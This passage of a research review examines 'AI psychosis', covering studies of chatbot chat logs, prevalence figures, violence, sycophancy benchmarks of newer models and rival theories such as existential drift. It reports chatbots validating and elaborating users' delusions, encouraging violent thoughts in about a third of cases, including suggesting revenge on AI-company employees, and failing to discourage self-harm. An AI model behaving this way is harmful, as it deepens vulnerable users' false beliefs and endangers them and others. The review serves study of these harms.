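| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

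Users strongly affect the chatbot's next reply, but this effect fades almost at once, while the chatbot's effect on users is weaker and lasts longer. The largest average effect is that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones, roughly equivalent to tripling the odds of another delusional reply. The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

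The chatbot's effect on itself makes sense because a language model processes the conversation so far, including any delusional replies of its own, before producing each new reply. This supports the idea that the exchange itself can keep a delusion going, even when the user's contributions vary.

The results show only a pattern in time and do not establish cause. An experiment that fed people delusions would be unethical, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something they did not measure could explain the results. For example, if a user was sleeping less each night, their messages might become more delusional whatever the chatbot replied. The labels also record whether a message endorses a delusion, not whether it adds anything new, so they would barely distinguish a chatbot that kept repeating a user's theory from one that helped invent it.

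### How common it is

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ordinary use instead. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, and had Claude models rate how far each might distort the user's view of reality. The models rated 0.076% as severe, about one in 1,300. The severe category covers fabricated information as well as replies that confirm delusional beliefs, so this figure is not a rate of delusion. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations.

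In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, Claude more often validated what users already believed than invented something false. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, and the claims grew during the conversation. Much of the distortion concerned what other people were thinking, which fits Osler's worry about one-sided accounts of quarrels and break-ups. This pattern fits less well with the idea that the chatbot invents the delusion. Torres may be a striking exception, and Chail closer to the usual pattern. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a belief that user and chatbot built up over several weeks.

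OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over half a million people. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to these emergencies, because a service that large would have many users with psychosis or mania even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health. Finding out would require comparing users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or following the same people from before they started using it.

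Clinical records include only what patients mention and staff write down. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, according to PsyPost. They found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have had harmful consequences, a count that Moore and colleagues cite. Østergaard, who worked on the study, expects many more cases to emerge, but told Neuroscience News that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in such notes.

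Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reported on a study of records of patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. Chatbots appeared to worsen symptoms in only a small fraction of patients, but 61% of those "AI psychosis" cases involved a first episode. This counts against the view that chatbots affect only people whose psychotic illness is already established.

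The chatbots may not have caused these first episodes. Psychosis usually begins in early adulthood, when many people use chatbots heavily, and doctors ask more about the lives of new patients than about those of patients they have treated for years. A "first episode" may also follow months of milder, undiagnosed symptoms. There is still little research on these questions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, of which only seven were mainly about AI psychosis.

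### From delusion to violence

Osler speculated that a chatbot's agreement might make people more likely to act on a delusion. The closest thing to a test of this is *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026), a study of 29 Quebec legal decisions about people with psychosis and delusions involving AI or related technology. In 15 cases, AI was central to the delusion, for example because the person believed it controlled their actions. Twelve of these people (80%) had been violent towards others, compared with 8 of the other 14 (57%).

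The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few cases, significance was very unlikely. The odds ratio was 2.91 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 13.45), so the data are compatible with somewhat lower odds of violence or with odds thirteen times as high. Decisions more often linked the violence directly to AI when AI was central (9 of 15 cases, against 2 of 14). This follows almost directly from the definition, since a delusion could count as AI-central because the person used AI to justify their behaviour.

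The study can't confirm or refute Osler's suggestion, because it selected people by the content of their delusions and did not examine whether a chatbot had agreed with them. Someone can believe that an AI controls the traffic lights without ever having used ChatGPT. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports more direct evidence from a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis. In one year she evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime. In one of these cases, the chatbot had expanded on the person's psychotic thinking.

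In the chat logs, chatbots sometimes agreed with users' plans as well as their beliefs. By Moore and colleagues' main count, when users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged them in 16.7% of cases and encouraged them in a third. One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards.

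### Do newer chatbots still agree?

Most of these logs come from GPT-4o, and developers may have since fixed the problem they show. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying 589 real conversation histories from 18 users to newer models. At each user message, the newer model replied to the original conversation up to that point, and another model judged the reply.

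The original replies had delusional content in 86.2% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced it in 15.6%. Part of this gap exists because the researchers had deliberately picked the worst stretches of conversation. When they ran GPT-4o again, it produced delusional content in only 50.3% of cases, which is the fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 still did far better than that, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 64.1% and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 about 70%. Newer models were not always better, even within the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond with users about twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

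Models did worse in longer conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, a model failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content as conversations grew longer. Osler's argument concerns people who talk to a chatbot for weeks, so tests with short conversations will make the models look safer than they are for such people. But because the replay method used messages that users had already written, it can't show whether a more sceptical reply would have changed the conversation for the better.

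*FIGS* (2026) tested more recent models for sycophancy in general, not only towards delusions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half of cases or more. So Osler's premise that chatbots tend to agree with their users still holds, though much more for some models than for others.

The same tests show that developers could reduce sycophancy with a simple instruction. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its failure rate fell to 3.1%. But its rate of cold or paternalistic replies rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and users had complained that GPT-5 was cold.

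## 2026: rival explanations and Osler's later work

If chatbots do harm mainly by agreeing too much, it may be possible to explain the reported cases without placing any part of a delusion in the chatbot. Psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed several such explanations. These explanations describe the conversations much as Osler does, so it matters whether they predict anything that her account does not.

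### Technological folie à deux

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues applied the term to chatbots in *Technological folie à deux*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Mental Health* published in 2026. They describe how a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the user becomes more certain of it. The user's next message is then more suspicious, and so is the chatbot's reply.

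They tried this out in a simulation in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation opened with the user complaining that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers made the simulated users paranoid to different degrees and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

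Paranoia spread in both directions. The chatbot's paranoia rating predicted the user's in the next message, with a regression coefficient of 0.374, and the user's rating predicted the chatbot's with a coefficient of 0.450. These figures control for the pairing of personas, the stage of the conversation and each speaker's own earlier paranoia.

The simulation shows that the loop can run between two language models. But a language model continuing a paranoid conversation will tend to write something paranoid whether it is playing the user or the chatbot, while a real person might get bored, or call the colleague and ask about lunch. The chat logs of 19 real users are stronger evidence for the loop, because a two-way model fitted them better than a one-way model.

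Dohnány and colleagues treat the delusion as the user's. When they write of a chatbot's "beliefs", they mean only that it can play the part of someone who has them. They expect some users to be at greater risk, such as people with psychosis who form confident beliefs on little evidence. Osler's account emphasizes how closely a person relies on the chatbot. A study that measured both users' prior vulnerability and their reliance on the chatbot could show which matters more.

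One finding they cite is awkward for Osler. In a general-knowledge task, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that changes in people's beliefs depended more on how intelligent they thought a chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. If the same were true of delusions, chatbots would persuade people more as experts than as companions. But answering general-knowledge questions is very different from asking a chatbot whether it still loves you, as Chail asked Sarai.

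### Counting agreement as evidence

The loop works only if the chatbot's agreement makes the user more confident. It might do so because the user treats each agreement as new evidence. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour is spying on them, which is odds of 1 to 9. The user assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 2, and it means that each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements, which the user treats as independent:

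odds = (1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9, so probability = 32/41, or about 78%

But a chatbot that always agrees would also agree if the neighbour were innocent. The true likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the user's estimate should stay at 10% however many times the chatbot agrees. Even if the chatbot sometimes disagreed, five agreements in one conversation would not be independent, because each reply builds on the ones before.

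Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, also treat a chatbot's replies as testimony that a user weighs. They suggest that warmth, memory and a consistent persona may lead users to give it more weight. According to Augustin and colleagues, there is some evidence that chatbots become more sycophantic when users sound more certain. If so, the chatbot's agreement becomes weaker evidence as the user grows more convinced, and the mistake of trusting it gets worse as the conversation goes on.

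This explains how someone could come to believe something false, but not why they would keep believing it. If a sister's disagreement carried as much weight as a chatbot's agreement, five conversations with her would bring the user's confidence back down to 10%. People with delusions are not usually talked out of them so easily. A full explanation also has to account for why the user stops giving weight to the sister's opinion.

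### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues propose an amplification spiral with two parts besides sycophancy: linguistic alignment and hyperpersonalised generation. Linguistic alignment means copying how the user writes. In one of their cases, a man panicked because he thought his AI partner, Xia, had disappeared. Google's Gemini usually gave him long replies, but answered his short, frightened sentences with short ones. Hyperpersonalised generation means producing new material from the user's history and ideas, as when ChatGPT claimed to find references to Soelberg's mother in a restaurant receipt.

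Augustin and colleagues separate the three features because a chatbot can have one without the others. It could copy a user's style while disagreeing, or agree without adding anything. Their proposal is easier to test than Osler's because researchers could vary one feature at a time, using harmless beliefs and healthy volunteers, and see which feature makes people more certain. They suspect that sycophancy matters most. Osler's examples usually combine all three features, so her account gives developers little guidance on which to change first.

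There is separate evidence for each feature, but not for the claim that they combine to produce delusions. Augustin and colleagues call the spiral a hypothesis and say that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The headline of Dupré (2026), "New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis", went further, although the article itself was more careful.

### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor, object

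Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous took another approach in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They sorted cases by the part that AI plays in them. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explained the four roles in an interview with Harvard. Osler's account covers some of them better than others:

| Role | What it means | Does Osler's account cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The AI triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness | Only if user and chatbot also develop the belief together |
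| Amplifier | The AI worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history | Only if the chatbot affirms or adds to the belief |
| Coauthor | A story that develops over time encourages the user to take risky actions | Yes |
| Object | The delusion is about the AI | Not by itself |

Torous's example of an amplifier shows why the second row needs its condition. A patient who is managing a mental illness well starts a romance with a chatbot, stays up all night talking to it and sees less of other people. The lost sleep and isolation could make the patient ill again even if the chatbot never said anything false. Neither Osler's account nor accounts based on agreement explain such a case.

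The roles can overlap, since catalyst and amplifier depend on the user's medical history and the other two depend on the content of the delusion. Torres would fit three of them, because he reported no relevant history, ChatGPT supplied much of the story, and he came to believe that ChatGPT was sentient. Torous lists Chail's case under coauthor, which seems to overstate the chatbot's part in a plan that was months old when Chail downloaded the app.

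The typology is also more useful to a doctor than asking where a delusion is located. Torous describes someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. He thinks true catalyst cases are very rare, and says his clinic never saw the surge in patients that news coverage had led him to expect.

### What is wrong with "AI psychosis"

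By May 2026 Osler was criticizing the term "AI psychosis", which she had used in her own paper's title. She and Kasper Møller Nielsen, of the University of Copenhagen's Center for Subjectivity Research, think it groups together conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to separate. They single out a 2025 definition by Au Yeung and others that included any worsening of psychiatric symptoms after heavy use of AI. Under that definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who slept worse after heavy chatbot use would have AI psychosis, even if they knew what was real. Au Yeung and colleagues have since narrowed the definition to psychotic symptoms, and mention "AI-associated delusions" as an alternative name.

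A narrower definition solves only part of the problem. Nielsen and Osler borrow Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content. Remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are different experiences with the same content. Similarly, people with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different treatment. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI would also classify them by content and overlook such differences. The form of these delusions does not set them apart either, because grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions occur in many disorders.

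The content is not very new. In 1810 John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885 a patient named Perewalow complained that people were using a special machine to put disturbing images into his head. Nielsen and Osler call such changes "old wine in new bottles", a phrase from an earlier study of schizophrenic delusions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, also consider AI psychosis a familiar illness in a contemporary form, but add that a chatbot makes collusion easier because it replies.

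Nielsen and Osler accept that the relationship between user and chatbot may be new. This qualification is important because a chatbot can affirm a user's delusions, which the air loom never did for Matthews.

They also reject the term "AI-induced psychosis". They compare it to "job loss psychosis", since even psychosis that follows drug use seems to depend partly on the person's predispositions. This is a fair warning against blaming the chatbot alone. Less convincingly, they suggest that there would be many more cases if chatbots could cause psychosis in people without existing problems. But a real cause may only rarely produce its effect. Peanuts, for example, cause severe allergic reactions, though most people eat them safely.

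They think *folie à deux* fits badly because, in the classic description, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic. A chatbot cannot be psychotic, but its user may be. Augustin and colleagues agree that the phrase is only a metaphor. The mismatch is a good reason to drop the name, but the feedback loop can occur without the chatbot being ill, and Dohnány and colleagues never claimed that it was.

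Nielsen and Osler also worry about how the label affects users. People who love a chatbot or have picked up an odd belief from one may still have a firm grip on reality, and nobody diagnoses filmgoers who grieve for a character. Fear of being called psychotic might stop such chatbot users from talking to a doctor or their family. But Nielsen and Osler see a political use for the label, because it is alarming enough to make the public and politicians ask what AI companies are responsible for.

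Some of this criticism applies to Osler's own earlier, looser use of "delusion". LLM-Otto's search for his museum would hardly count as a delusion by the later paper's standards.

### Existential drift

The second half of Nielsen and Osler's paper proposes a different account of what long chatbot use can do. It draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of what experience is like for the person who has it. Phenomenologists think people live in a "lifeworld", Edmund Husserl's term for the everyday world they find already familiar and meaningful. Other people help make this world seem real because they see the same chair from another side and sometimes object to what one says about it.

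A chatbot cannot see the chair, but it can still seem to share the user's situation, and it rarely challenges what the user says. For most users it is one voice among many. For someone who is isolated or already unwell, it may become the main voice, and that person's sense of what is real and ordinary may gradually change. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift".

Suppose a woman spends every evening telling a chatbot about small coincidences, and it responds that each one is meaningful. She may never form a definite false belief that someone could correct, but buses and phone numbers no longer seem ordinary to her.

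Nielsen and Osler think this could happen in two ways, though they call the idea speculative. In one, the woman notices a gap between the world she shares with the chatbot and the one her sister lives in, and she begins to doubt her sister's. In the other, she doesn't notice the gap. Losing touch with other people would normally feel lonely, which might warn her that something was wrong, but the chatbot's company keeps her from feeling that way. She believes she is living in a shared world, although no other person shares it.

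This helps with the problem the arithmetic left unsolved. If the woman has drifted far enough, she and her sister no longer see the same world, so her sister's objections carry little weight with her. It would also explain why correcting one false belief might do little good.

Nielsen and Osler contrast existential drift with "epistemic drift", a term they take from Morrin's team. They describe epistemic drift as the adoption or reinforcement of false or unusual beliefs, and existential drift as a change in the background that makes beliefs seem plausible. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because the definition they quote from Morrin's team includes a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality", which is more than a change in particular beliefs. Pollak and colleagues, who include Morrin, use "belief shift" for a single change of mind and "epistemic drift" for a more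 lasting change in how someone forms beliefs. Existential drift adds the claim that things may feel different to a person before they have judged anything.

The unnoticed form seems hard to test for. The user cannot report it, and a contented person who talks to a chatbot every night may look the same to others whether or not they have drifted. Tests that count delusional statements would also miss it.

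Existential drift also differs from psychosis. People in cults and conspiracy groups may drift in a similar way, although they have other people for company. Nielsen and Osler think that drift may contribute to psychosis in people with other predispositions. They also think that a person in psychosis can no longer set their own perspective aside and see things as others would.

Nielsen and Osler criticise Hudon and Stip's *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025) on similar grounds. Hudon and Stip compare heavy chatbot use to "phenomenological autism", an older psychiatric idea of withdrawal from the shared world in schizophrenia, distinct from the developmental condition. Nielsen and Osler recognise their own idea in this comparison but think it confuses a specific feature of schizophrenia with something much more general. However, Hudon and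 Stip do offer a clearer test, proposing to measure whether longer or later use of chatbots is more harmful to people with a history of trauma, poor sleep or unusual beliefs.

### Has Osler given up distributed delusions?

Nielsen and Osler do not discuss distributed cognition. They cite Osler's earlier article for its points about sycophancy and about chatbots that seem like other people, which it calls quasi-Others. They leave out its discussion of chatbots as cognitive artefacts, including the example of Otto and his notebook.

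The new paper extends the old one's account of how chatbots affect people. Osler had already argued that a chatbot's agreement makes a private belief feel shared, and the later paper applies this to a person's whole sense of reality. But it comes closer to replacing than extending the earlier claim about where delusions are. Existential drift happens to the user, with the chatbot helping to cause it. The argument doesn't require any part of the user's mind to be outside the head, so a philosopher who sided with Adams and Aizawa could accept all of it.

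Osler has not withdrawn the earlier thesis, and it is compatible with the later one, since a user might work out a belief with a chatbot and also drift. The change of emphasis removes one difficulty. A chatbot cannot easily be both part of the user's own thinking and an outsider who confirms it, but in the later paper it only has to seem like an outsider.

### Replies and neighbouring accounts

Published responses have borrowed from Osler more than they have argued with her. The fullest use of her theory is in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, which extends it. According to this review, the user hands over to the chatbot the work of making the delusional story coherent and justifying it, while the chat history serves as an archive of proof. The review adds an emotional starting point, with anxiety tending to lead to beliefs about persecution and elation to beliefs about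 greatness. But it adopts the idea of distributed delusions without answering the coupling objection, and it keeps the term "AI-induced psychosis". Augustin and colleagues make more limited use of Osler, citing her remarks on why lonely or ashamed people turn to chatbots.

Pollak and colleagues describe "philosophical vertigo", a condition close to existential drift in which people feel disoriented because AI unsettles their ideas of what a mind is and whom to trust. They think that news and advertising can cause it in people who have never used a chatbot, and that it may leave those people more open to persuasion when they do. They also suggest that older people may find it more disturbing to change their minds about whether a machine can be conscious, because they grew up with a firmer line between people and machines. Osler's account gives no reason to expect the condition in people who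 have never used a chatbot, or to expect this difference by age.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, keep the phrase *folie à deux*. They argue that user and chatbot share the form of a relationship, with only one person in it, rather than a belief. "Ontological dissonance" is their term for the conflict between a chatbot's language, which implies that somebody is there, and the absence of anyone. They find it even in routine technical exchanges. When a user asked a chatbot why it had miscalculated a cryptographic code, it answered that it had been lazy and overconfident, as if it were a person with character flaws.

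Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that a lonely or distressed user may resolve the conflict by deciding that somebody is there after all, but trapped or silenced. The user then takes the chatbot's mistakes and disclaimers as further signs of a hidden person. This fits the case of Torres, who came to believe in a sentient AI after ChatGPT said it had been lying to him. On the arithmetic of agreement, users who learn that chatbots agree with almost anything should stop counting that agreement as evidence, but Brosnahan and Lipińska expect warnings of this kind often to fail. The patient at UCSF already understood how chatbots worked when she began looking for her brother in one.
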